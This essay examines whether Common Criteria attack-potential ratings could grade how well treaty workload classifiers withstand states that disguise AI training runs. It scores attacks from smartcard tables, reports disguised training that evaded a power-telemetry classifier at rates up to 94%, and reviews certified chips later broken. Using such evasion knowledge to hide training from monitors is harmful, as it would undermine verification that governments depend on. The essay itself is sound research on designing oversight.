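# Attack-potential ratings from Common Criteria as a model for certifying AI compute classifiers under a treaty

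## Treaty classifiers and security certification: the background

A workload classifier uses measurements such as power draw to judge whether computer chips are training an AI model, running one, or doing something else. Several proposed international agreements on AI would need something like this, because they would ban large training runs but let countries keep using the models they already have. A monitored state might want to train in secret and be able to spend heavily on disguising it. Anyone relying on the classifier therefore needs to know how capable a cheater it can withstand, which its accuracy alone does not show.

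Makers and buyers of secure IT products have faced a similar problem for decades. Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying such products, scores an attack by the effort it takes and grades a product by how strong an attacker it withstood in testing. The question is whether a treaty body could grade workload classifiers the same way.

### Training, inference and the proposed agreements

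A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce answers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run data through the model to get an output. In the backward pass, they work out how each weight contributed to the error, and in the optimizer update they change the weights accordingly. Inference has only the forward pass.

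A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so training on a given stretch of text uses roughly three times the energy of inference on the same text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a constraint that no evader can remove, because a party hiding its training can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot skip the work. The ratio holds per word of text, though, and a power meter can't measure how much text is processed, so a classifier has to distinguish training from inference by the pattern of the measurements.

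The usual reason for a treaty to restrict training but allow inference is that the size of a training run is, for now, a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model could be. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give this reason in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but expect the proxy to weaken as better algorithms get more out of less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the proxy in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation), require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP,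 so the ban would start a little below models that already exist. Any cluster stronger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where monitoring would start with telling inference from training.

Measuring the chips from outside is appealing because inspectors could enforce such a rule without having the chips switched off or reading the code. Scher and Thiergart note that switching the chips off would also stop valuable and perhaps critical services. Reading the code would reveal a model's weights and design, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

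The proposals rely on workload classification to different degrees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. In one layer, power meters and similar sensors help check that a data centre's declared work accounts for all the computing it did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for finding unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, including energy monitoring and chips that automatically report forbidden use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and places workload classification among the automated checks for facilities already under control, alongside inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, with complete shutdown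 as the last resort. On that view, a good classifier mainly lets the parties avoid a shutdown, and it does not help with data centres that nobody has found.

In late 2026 these agreements exist only as proposals. In August, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) still treated a deal between Washington and Beijing on declaring large training runs as hypothetical, assuming without establishing that both governments would want it.

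### What the classifier measures

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, sampled once a second: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in and out of the chip. None of these reveals the model, the data or the code. The researchers computed summary features from stretches of the readings and gave them to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 400) into a probability that the chip is training. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the probability at which it raises an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training would set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably set a higher one to avoid bothering customers.

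But they reach the monitor through software that the operator controls, so a state could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari assume protective hardware that prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled ten million times a second. If the auditor owns the probe, the operator cannot forge the readings and has to change the computation itself to mislead the auditor. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training, probably because memory speed limits it, which makes the chip's power draw dip briefly. This method requires physical access to the chips, and likely a continuing presence on site.

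### Why a high score on honest work says little

Rahman and Tajdari first trained a classifier on honest workloads only. It classified other honest workloads correctly 97.6% of the time on average. They then tested it on a first round of disguised training runs, and it recognised between 6% and 96% of them, depending on the disguise.

A hypothetical facility runs 1,000 jobs in a month, of which 990 are inference and ten are forbidden training jobs using the disguise that worked best. At those rates, the classifier labels about 966 of the inference jobs correctly and raises false alarms on the other 24. It catches, on average, fewer than one of the ten training jobs, but its accuracy for the month is still 96.7%. An inspector who followed up every alarm would investigate about forty inference jobs for each training job found.

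Let p(w) be the share of a test made up of workloads of kind w, and c(w) the chance that the classifier labels that kind correctly. The classifier's accuracy on the test is the sum of p(w) × c(w) over all kinds. The tester sets p(w) by choosing what goes into the test, but an evader need not use the same mix. An evader looks for the disguise with the lowest c(w) and uses it every time. A treaty party therefore needs to know the minimum of c(w) over all the disguises that the evader could devise and has the resources to use.

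That minimum depends on who the evader is. A small company with a week can devise fewer disguises than a state with a year, a staff of specialists and a stolen copy of the classifier. Scher and Thiergart, who take well-resourced states as the main threat, think many classification methods based on outside measurements look easy to fool if the evader accepts slower training, which a state could tolerate. They are more hopeful where inspectors get temporary access to the code and can record what an approved job looks like. Security certification takes the opponent's strength into account, which a single accuracy figure does not.

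### Common Criteria: origin, documents and roles

Common Criteria grew out of three older sets of rules, according to the history page of the Common Criteria portal. The US Department of Defense had TCSEC, known as the Orange Book. Canada had derived its CTCPEC from the Orange Book, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had developed ITSEC. A company selling in several of these markets risked needing a separate evaluation of the same product in each. The six governments merged the schemes in the mid-1990s. The result became an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, in 1999, and an arrangement for mutual recognition of certificates followed in 2000. The standard is still being revised, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of its first part.

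An evaluation starts by defining what will be tested. The general model in Common Criteria (2022) calls this the target of evaluation, meaning a particular set of hardware, firmware or software, possibly with its manuals. The target can be only part of a product, so a product's listing in the official catalogue does not mean that the whole product was evaluated.

The developer then writes a security target, the document stating what the developer claims for the product. It sets out the threats the product should counter, the rules of the organisation that will use it, and the assumptions about its surroundings. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a threat that an attacker tries to intercept the product's communications, and of an assumption that the product sits in a locked area. The assumptions matter a great deal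 because the evaluation does not check whether they hold where the buyer installs the product. Groups of users can also write a protection profile, a template of requirements for a type of product.

An evaluation laboratory, which is an independent, licensed firm or institute, then examines the product and its documents, tests and attacks the product, and writes a report with a verdict of pass or fail. A certification body reviews the report and issues the certificate. These bodies appear on the Common Criteria portal as national schemes. The second body is there because many of the criteria call for expert judgement, experts differ, and a common review makes the verdicts more consistent. The standard itself, however, leaves the rules of certification to the schemes.

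Much of this applies easily to a workload classifier. The target of evaluation would be a named version of the software, with its sensors, the types of chip it monitors and the probability at which it raises an alarm. The security target would list Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that nobody forges the readings. A treaty party reading the certificate would then know that it gives no assurance about forged readings, and that another safeguard has to deal with them.

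### Two scales that are easy to confuse

The best-known number in Common Criteria is the evaluation assurance level, which runs from EAL1 to EAL7. It records how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Sun and colleagues stress that it does not measure how secure the product is. A product with a higher level may be less secure in a given use than one with a lower level, because the two may claim different security features.

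The resistance level is a separate grade that describes how strong an attacker the product can withstand. It has four steps, Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High, based on attack potential, which Common Criteria defines as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a weakness. That effort depends on the attacker's expertise and resources, among other factors. The two grades are linked, because an assurance level includes a requirement to search for weaknesses, and the more demanding versions of that requirement assume a stronger attacker. But a thorough examination does not guarantee strong resistance, which matters for treaties. A laboratory could read every line of a classifier's code, audit its training data and rerun all its tests, and then find that an evader with modest skills and resources can defeat it in an afternoon.

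In Common Criteria, a residual vulnerability is a weakness that attackers of the expected strength cannot exploit in the product's normal operating environment but a stronger attacker could. A product can pass evaluation with such weaknesses.

### What the treaty body would be signing

A treaty body might state that a classifier was "shown to resist evaders up to level X". To support that claim, it would need evidence that competent people had tried to beat the classifier with the effort level X allows, and had failed. It would need an agreed definition of defeat, since hiding an hour of training is much easier than hiding a whole run. It would also need a scale on which two laboratories would give the same attack the same rating. In making the claim, the body would also openly concede that an evader above level X might succeed.

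O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want the hardware behind AI verification to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. If the most likely treaty evader is a state, only the highest attack-potential ratings are of much use, and a scale designed for IT products may not cover attackers that capable. According to Common Criteria itself, applying the standard to unsuitable products, or with unsuitable methods, can give meaningless results.

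A rating also would not settle how much resistance is enough. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a figure produced by seismologists. A resistance level would describe the uncertainty, but governments would still have to decide whether to accept it.

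Nobody appears to have proposed such a rating for AI verification. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They and Wasil and colleagues call for red teaming, in which friendly experts deliberately try to defeat a system, but neither group specifies how a red team should report its result so that a foreign government can use it. Daley comes closer, proposing tests under threat models that the parties agree on in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. For the more sensitive tests, he suggests a jointly trusted panel that would keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions. The panel could report those conclusions as a resistance level.

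## How Common Criteria scores an attack

To find a product's resistance level, an evaluation laboratory looks for the successful attack that takes the least effort and scores that effort as the attack potential. Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its table assigns points only for expertise and resources. Motivation affects the score indirectly, since a strongly motivated attacker will probably acquire more of both. The methodology does not try to convert motivation into a probability of attack, which is difficult except at the extremes.

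### The five factors

The general table in the 2022 edition of the evaluation methodology has five factors. The laboratory picks a level for each and adds up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0); 1 week (1); 2 weeks (2); 1 month (4); 2 months (7); 3 months (10); 4 months (13); 5 months (15); 6 months (17); longer (19) |
| Expertise | layman (0); proficient (3); expert (6); multiple experts (8) |
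| Knowledge of the target | public (0); restricted (3); sensitive (7); critical (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access (0); easy (1); moderate (4); difficult (10); none (the attack cannot succeed) |
| Equipment | standard (0); specialised (4); bespoke (7); multiple bespoke (9) |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, working out a method and carrying out the attack. Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation, so five cryptographers count as one expert.

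The score for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information that the attack requires. Information counts as restricted if the developer shares it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and as critical if only a few individuals know it. A developer can therefore raise the score by guarding its design documents better, without changing the product.

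The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many copies the attack uses up, and how likely somebody is to notice. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if the attacker needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Sometimes there is no window, as when an attack on a key takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week, so the attack fails however skilled the attacker is.

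In an example from IPA, the Japanese certification body, an expert adapts an attack tool from the internet and breaks the product within two weeks. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for a specialised tool, a total of 12. Where the description leaves a factor open, IPA assumes the worst case for the product. Here it assumes a public design and unlimited access, which add no points.

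Common Criteria includes a worked example of a much weaker product, a terminal that asks for a pass number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers. The system also rejects 14 simple sequences such as 4567, leaving 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can try 60 numbers an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 tries, half the total, which takes about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge can do this within a week, so the attack scores 1.

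### From points to a grade

| Score of the attack | Attacker it needs | Attacker the product resists | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

AVA_VAN is the family of vulnerability-analysis requirements, and a developer chooses which of its five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, to claim. In the table, the attacker needed to carry out an attack is one grade above the strongest attacker the product resists. In an example from Common Criteria, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and a laboratory finds a working attack worth 21 points. The attack requires a High attacker, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate and fails its evaluation. A product vulnerable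 to IPA's 12-point attack could meet AVA_VAN.2 but not AVA_VAN.3.

The laboratory lists the possible attacks and scores each on paper. It then tests them where necessary and sorts them into those that worked and those that did not. The product fails if even one working attack scores below the claimed level. The grade therefore depends on the weakest point the laboratory found, unlike a classifier's accuracy, which is an average.

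Evaluators may choose a value between two levels when a case falls near a boundary. They may also depart from the method's result if an attack depends on unlikely luck, which the points don't reflect. They also have to consider weaknesses in combination, because one can make another easier to exploit, and several that look hard to exploit separately may be easier together.

The scale also gives the same top grade to every attack worth 25 points or more, even though the five factors can add up to 57.

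### The smartcard table

Smartcards, such as bank cards, carry a small chip that protects secret keys. A group of chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers developed a separate scoring table for them. According to Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, the group did this because researchers attack smartcards intensively, the methods change very quickly, and a powerful attack does not have to be costly.

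European laboratories use the version that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It appeared in February 2025 as a draft without legal force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025. Certifications already under way may keep using the earlier version.

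| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under 1 hour (0); under 1 day (1); under 1 week (2); under 1 month (3); over 1 month (5); over 4 months (6); not practical (*) | under 1 hour (0); under 1 day (3); under 1 week (4); under 1 month (6); over 1 month (8); over 4 months (10); not practical (*) |
| Expertise | layman (0); proficient (2); expert (5); multiple expert (7) | layman (0); proficient (2); expert (4); multiple expert (6) |
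| Knowledge of the target | public (0); restricted (2); sensitive (4); critical (6); critical+ (9); not practical (*) | public (0); restricted (2); sensitive (3); critical (5); critical+ or not practical (*) |
| Access (number of samples) | under 10 (0); under 30 (1); under 100 (2); over 100 (3); not practical (*) | under 10 (0); under 30 (2); under 100 (4); over 100 (6); not practical (*) |
| Equipment | none (0); standard (1); specialised (3); bespoke (5); multiple bespoke (7) | none (0); standard (2); specialised (4); bespoke (6); multiple bespoke (8) |
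| Open samples or samples with known secrets | public or not required (0); restricted (2); sensitive (5); critical (9); not practical, for known secrets only (*) | not applicable |

An asterisk marks an attack that would be useless to an attacker, and a single asterisk gives a High rating whatever the other points are. If there is no asterisk, the laboratory adds the points in both columns and looks up the grade for the total.

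ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) contains a separate EU table for larger devices with protective casings, such as payment terminals. Its points and thresholds also differ. For example, an expert adds 2 points for identification, compared with 5 for a smartcard.

| Product resists attackers up to | Smartcards | Devices with security boxes |
|---|---|---|
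| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 and above | 35 and above |

### Two phases and a script

Identification means devising the attack and showing once that it succeeds, while exploitation means repeating it on another copy of the product. The general methodology gives one set of points for the whole attack. The smartcard industry wanted to separate the two phases because a bank that issues millions of cards needs to know how hard an attack will be once somebody has published the instructions.

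The method assumes that the identification phase produces a script of step-by-step instructions, which a different attacker then follows. The second attacker usually needs less skill and inside information, because the script already contains the difficult parts. ENISA describes this assumption as the worst case, since rival criminal groups might not share what they learn. If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores zero, because the script can include the key.

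Time counts for more in the exploitation column. Three weeks adds 3 points if spent devising an attack and 6 if spent repeating it. This weighting makes sense for a product that exists in millions of copies, because slow repetition protects the other cards even after the method is public. It makes less sense when there are few targets and the first success does most of the damage.

When a kind of attack is new, the first products tested against it get points for the time and expertise that went into developing the attack. The certification body then sets a date after which those points no longer count, because it considers the method standard practice by then.

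Laboratories often estimate the exploitation points without repeating the attack in full. They have to give their reasons, and the developer can challenge the score before certification. If the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides.

### Time, samples and equipment

An attack is "not practical" in time if it would take too long to be worth anything to the attacker. The threshold depends on how the card is used. If an online service cancels the keys within days of a customer reporting a card lost, even a one-week attack is too slow. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. For cases with no clear scenario, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long issuers use a generation of cards before replacing it.

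The points measure the attacker's time, not the laboratory's. Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, so they have to extrapolate for longer attacks. They can use the "over four months" level only if they have measurements of how the time grows with the difficulty of the task. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, described real attackers' resources as unlimited and laboratories' resources as unfortunately limited. According to the paper, the mismatch was worst for products in public use, which attackers can study freely.

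The smartcard table replaces the window of opportunity with the number of samples. The assumption is that an attacker can buy cards and work on them in private for as long as necessary, so access is rated only by how many cards the attack uses up. An attack may need many cards because it destroys them or because it succeeds on only a fraction of them. The number becomes "not practical" at a limit that depends on n, the number of cards the manufacturer expects to make. The limit is the lower of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²) for identification, and the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³) for exploitation. For 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248.

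The smartcard table counts samples but leaves out the attacker's risk of getting caught. The general table includes that risk in the window of opportunity, and the table for security boxes scores samples and window of opportunity separately. A workload classifier monitors continuously, so a rating based on the smartcard table would omit the risk of detection, which is one of the evader's main difficulties.

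For equipment, the main criterion is the purchase price of each tool or workstation, not of the whole attack. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A high-end GPU card counts as standard, while a high-end electron microscope is bespoke. Rating each tool by price works well for laboratory attacks that depend on one expensive machine, but less well when the attacker's advantage is a very large number of ordinary machines. The definition of specialised equipment mentions hundreds of PCs linked over the internet, but the price bands do not distinguish hundreds of machines from hundreds of thousands.

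### Open samples

An open sample is a copy of the product on which the evaluator can run test software or switch off protections. In a sample with known secrets, the protections stay on but the evaluator knows the key. Both kinds of sample save time. In some attacks, for example, the evaluator shines light on a chip to cause a useful error. This may take a huge number of tries at different positions and timings, and the real product may disable itself when it detects one. On an open sample, the evaluator can look for weak spots without that risk and then return to the real product.

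Most attackers have no open samples, so the laboratory calculates the identification score twice. The first calculation uses the effort the evaluator spent, plus points for how hard the open sample would be to obtain. The second estimates the effort needed without an open sample. The laboratory uses the lower total, and ENISA expects the two to be close.

Suppose an expert with specialised tools and restricted information can identify an attack in less than a week using an open sample that the developer guards as sensitive. Identification scores 2 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for knowledge, 0 for access and 3 for equipment, plus 5 for the open sample, which makes 17. Without the open sample, the expert would need more than a month and about 20 cards, which raises time to 5 and access to 1, for a total of 16. If exploitation adds 9 points either way, the totals are 26 and 25, and the final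 score is the lower one, 25, or Moderate. If the laboratory had counted only its own effort and left out the points for the open sample, the score would have been 21, and the product would have dropped to Enhanced-Basic because of a shortcut that attackers may not have.

The lower-score rule has an exception. An attack counts as not practical if it is not practical without the open sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the function in question on products in the field. The product then rates High against an attack that the laboratory may have carried out successfully with the sample. The exception therefore depends heavily on the developer keeping such samples from attackers. It also depends on no similar product with fewer protections being on the market, and the developer must provide an analysis of that risk.

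### Scoring the theft of an AES key

In *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, Thiebeauld (2015) scored a statistical attack that extracts a full AES key from a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip. AES is a widely used encryption standard. In one such attack, correlation power analysis, the attacker records the chip's power draw many times while it uses the key and checks which guesses about the key fit the measurements.

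| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under one month: 3 | under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Samples | under 10: 0 | under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, so the chip resists attackers with up to Moderate attack potential, provided nobody finds a lower-scoring attack. The 2025 table gives the same result. Thiebeauld then compared the 26 with a requirement of 31, the lowest score for High. The chip falls five points short.

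Six of the 26 points are for the critical design information needed to devise the attack. If that information leaked to the public, the score would fall to 20 and the chip would drop two grades, to Basic, even though the chip itself had not changed. The score would rise to 31 if following the script took more than a month instead of less than a day, because exploitation time would then add 8 points instead of 3.

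The grade also depends on which table is used. Suppose the whole attack took three weeks and the attacker owned the card, so access was unlimited. On the general table, it would score 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for critical information and 4 for equipment, for a total of 25, which is enough for High. The same attack on the same chip would earn a better grade under the general rules than under the smartcard rules.

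### Why add the points?

There is no proof in the method that time, skill and equipment belong in a sum, but adding them is practical because attackers can often replace one resource with another, for example by hiring an expert or buying a better tool to save time. A sum allows for such trades and ranks very different attacks on a single scale, so laboratories in different countries can compare them. Common Criteria states that its values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies.

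The evidence that the order is sensible comes from practice. Merle presented the smartcard table as the result of years of use, and the group tested it by scoring standard attacks to check the ratings. The group has also changed the values over time; a critical open sample, for example, was worth 6 points in Merle's version and is worth 9 today. So the points record expert agreement about smartcard attacks more than they measure cost, and they are only as reliable as the set of known attacks they are based on.

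The tables also score time differently. In the general table, each additional month from the first to the fourth adds three points, so the scale is linear over that range. In the identification column of the smartcard table, the limits of an hour, a day, a week and a month are one point apart, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. Going from just under one month to just under four adds nine points in the general table and two in the smartcard table. Anyone designing a table for patient attackers would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice could change a product's rating by a grade or more.

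The same total can also describe very different attackers. On the general table, an expert with bespoke equipment and one day scores 13, and so does a layman who works for four months with ordinary tools. A buyer worried about only one of them learns little from the total. Common Criteria also lets whoever writes the requirements set a level for individual factors instead, such as expert attackers with specialised equipment. This keeps the information about the type of attacker, but there is no longer a single ranking.

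Adding the scores for the two phases has a similar drawback. An attack that is hard to devise but trivial to repeat can get the same score as one that is easy to devise but slow to repeat, although the first is much more dangerous once its script is public. ENISA adds the scores because the two phases together make up the complete attack.

The laboratory scores the whole attack path once instead of adding up scores for its separate steps. ENISA explains in the rules for security boxes that adding them up would count the same tools and expertise several times.

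### GlobalPlatform's criticism

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that certifies secure chips and the protected areas of phone processors, uses the smartcard method to rate attacks. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs its group of attack experts, argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that the method is "applied in places it was never intended to be used" because few other accepted methods exist.

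The method suits smart cards that share secret keys, run simple software and rarely receive updates. An attacker has to get hold of the card, and one stolen key can endanger a whole class of cards. A modern phone has its own key, so stealing that key breaks only that phone unless the attacker can easily repeat the theft on others. Phones are also online and regularly patched, which makes remote attacks the greater worry. The number of samples an attacker needs is of little use in rating these attacks, since it mainly matters for physical attacks that destroy the device.

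O'Donoghue also objects that the method does not adequately deal with attacks that combine several weaknesses. One attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor chained four weaknesses, each of which scores only 6 to 8 points for identification on its own. Nearly all successful remote attacks on such protected areas need several weaknesses, and most weaknesses turn out to be useless to an attacker.

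Adding the four scores would give between 24 and 32 points, but it would count the same expert and the same computer four times. Scoring the path as a whole avoids this. If one expert with standard equipment needed more than a month for the whole path, identification would come to 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points, and a fifth weakness in the chain would add nothing unless it pushed the time past four months. The rule against double counting is reasonable, but it makes the score depend very little on how many separate obstacles the attacker had to overcome.

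GlobalPlatform is now working on ratings for software attacks. Its draft levels depend on how well the attacker knows the type of product, how much time the attacker has, and whether the tools are public or purpose-built. Thiebeauld had already noted in 2015 that several technologies had no rating table, and that only secure chips and terminals had an active committee of experts to maintain one. A workload classifier differs more from a smartcard than a phone does. Its designers could borrow the factors and the two phases, but they would need their own point values and a set of known evasions that specialists could use to check those values.

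## What a certificate of resistance asserts and how such certificates have held up

A certificate covers only the target of evaluation, in one version and one configuration. A product can therefore pass even if nobody examined the features its buyers use most, as Patel (2026), a former evaluator, points out in *SoK*, a survey of how Common Criteria evaluations fail.

The resistance level is a bolder claim, because it also concerns attacks that the laboratory never made.

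### From failed attacks to resistance

The reasoning behind "resistant to attackers with High attack potential" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The laboratory considered the relevant attack paths.
2. It scored each of them correctly.
3. The cheapest path that worked reached the threshold for the claimed level.
4. Therefore no cheaper path exists.

The third premise is simple arithmetic once the paths have been scored. The first two depend on the laboratory's imagination and judgement, and the conclusion follows only if the laboratory has found every path below the threshold, which is a very strong version of the first premise.

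A product's resistance is the true score of the lowest-scoring attack that works against it. The laboratory can score only the working attacks it found, and one it missed may score much lower. If its scores are right, the lowest is therefore an upper limit on the product's resistance, but a buyer needs a lower limit. If every attack the laboratory tried failed, it has no limit at all, only a record of what it tried.

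A laboratory's failure to find an attack below the threshold is still evidence that a product is resistant. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the laboratory would find such an attack if one existed. Suppose that 30% of products are vulnerable to an attack below the threshold, and that the laboratory finds one in 80% of those products. About 8% of the products that pass will still be vulnerable. If the laboratory finds one in only 30% of the vulnerable products, about 23% of those that pass will be vulnerable. Certificates don't include this detection rate, so two products with the same grade may deserve different amounts of trust.

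### The five AVA_VAN levels

The AVA_VAN level determines which material the evaluator searches for weaknesses and how strong an attacker the evaluator has to assume.

| Level | What the evaluator searches | Attacker to resist | EU assurance label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | public sources | Basic | substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | also the manuals and design documents | Basic | substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | also the source code or hardware design | Enhanced-Basic | high |
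| AVA_VAN.4 | the same material, methodically | Moderate | high |
| AVA_VAN.5 | the same material, methodically | High | high |

The EU labels in the last column come from *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency. They are easy to misread. *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, associates "high" assurance with attackers who have significant skills and resources. But a product can carry the EU's "high" label at AVA_VAN.3, where the laboratory assumed only an Enhanced-Basic attacker, two grades below High.

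At the low end, the analysis is shallower than most buyers imagine. Patel explains that in the type of evaluation common in the United States, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether they apply, assuming a Basic attacker with little time and ordinary equipment. Products submitted for certification tend to attract stronger attackers.

A product can pass with residual vulnerabilities, which are those that only an attacker stronger than the claimed level assumes could exploit. Malacario and colleagues compare this to accepting a residual risk. They add that attack potential leaves out how much damage a successful attack would do, because the standard assumes maximum damage in every case.

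A certification report may contain little about attackers stronger than the certified level. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, does not expect evaluators to test beyond the claimed level and requires them to report residual weaknesses only one grade above it (*Scheme Note 22*, 2020), because evaluators will typically not notice weaknesses that need a very strong attacker. A report on an AVA_VAN.2 product can therefore mention an attack that needs Enhanced-Basic potential and omit everything above that. If a treaty body certified a classifier up to Moderate and the likely evader was a state, the report would contain almost nothing about state-level attacks, which would matter most.

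### Three person-months and an extrapolation

For AVA_VAN.5, ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after the evaluator has finished the analysis on paper. For a product built on an already certified chip, it suggests one to three person-months. Laboratories may deviate if they explain why to the certification body. The guideline is meant to ensure that one laboratory's "High" rests on roughly as much searching as another's.

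A real attacker can spend far longer than the laboratory, so the laboratory has to extrapolate. It can leave an attack unfinished if it shows that the remaining steps are realistic. In ENISA's example, an experiment reveals part of a secret key and the attacker finds the rest by trying every possibility.

Suppose 40 bits of a key remain unknown and a computer can test ten million keys a second. Testing all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities takes about 30 hours. With 48 unknown bits, it takes 256 times as long, or nearly 11 months. On the smartcard table, moving from under a week to over four months adds 4 points for identification and 6 for exploitation. Recovering one more byte of the key in the laboratory's experiment could thus change the score by ten points and the grade by two steps.

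If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to do more tests than it planned. ENISA's demand that measurements support each estimate is sensible when an attack has partly succeeded. It helps much less when an attack has produced nothing, because there is no trend to extrapolate. The evaluator then has to judge whether the attack would have succeeded with another year or a better specialist.

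### Attack paths that the laboratories missed

The first premise has the worst record. The cases below come from accounts by the people who discovered the flaws and from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which traces several well-known flaws through the public certification documents.

| Flaw | Certified product | Time undetected | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips, EAL5+ | at least 5 years | a public key, and computing worth up to $76 (1024-bit key) or about $40,000 (2048-bit key) |
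| TPM-Fail (2019) | STMicroelectronics security chip, EAL4+ | about 1 year after the 2018 certificate | precise timing of the chip's signatures |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena smartcard, certified in 2012 | about 7 years | precise timing of thousands of signatures |
| Titan (2021) | NXP chips with a code library certified in 2010 | about 10 years | ten hours with the device and six hours of computing |
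| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | 14 years | a few minutes with the opened device, a setup costing about €10,000, and up to a day of computing |

ROCA was a flaw in how Infineon's chips created RSA keys. An RSA key is safe as long as nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, so an attacker could feasibly work them out for common key lengths without access to the chip. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre that helped find the flaw, reports about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys and estimates that the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

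The researchers found ROCA without taking a chip apart or seeing its code. They collected large numbers of keys from many makes of card and compared their statistics. Svenda (2025), one of the discoverers, says in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* that such work typically revealed some weakness, because testing a wide range of products amplifies differences otherwise too small to notice. Laboratories evaluate one product at a time, so they may never make that comparison. The scoring tables also award points if an attack needs secret design information, but finding ROCA required none.

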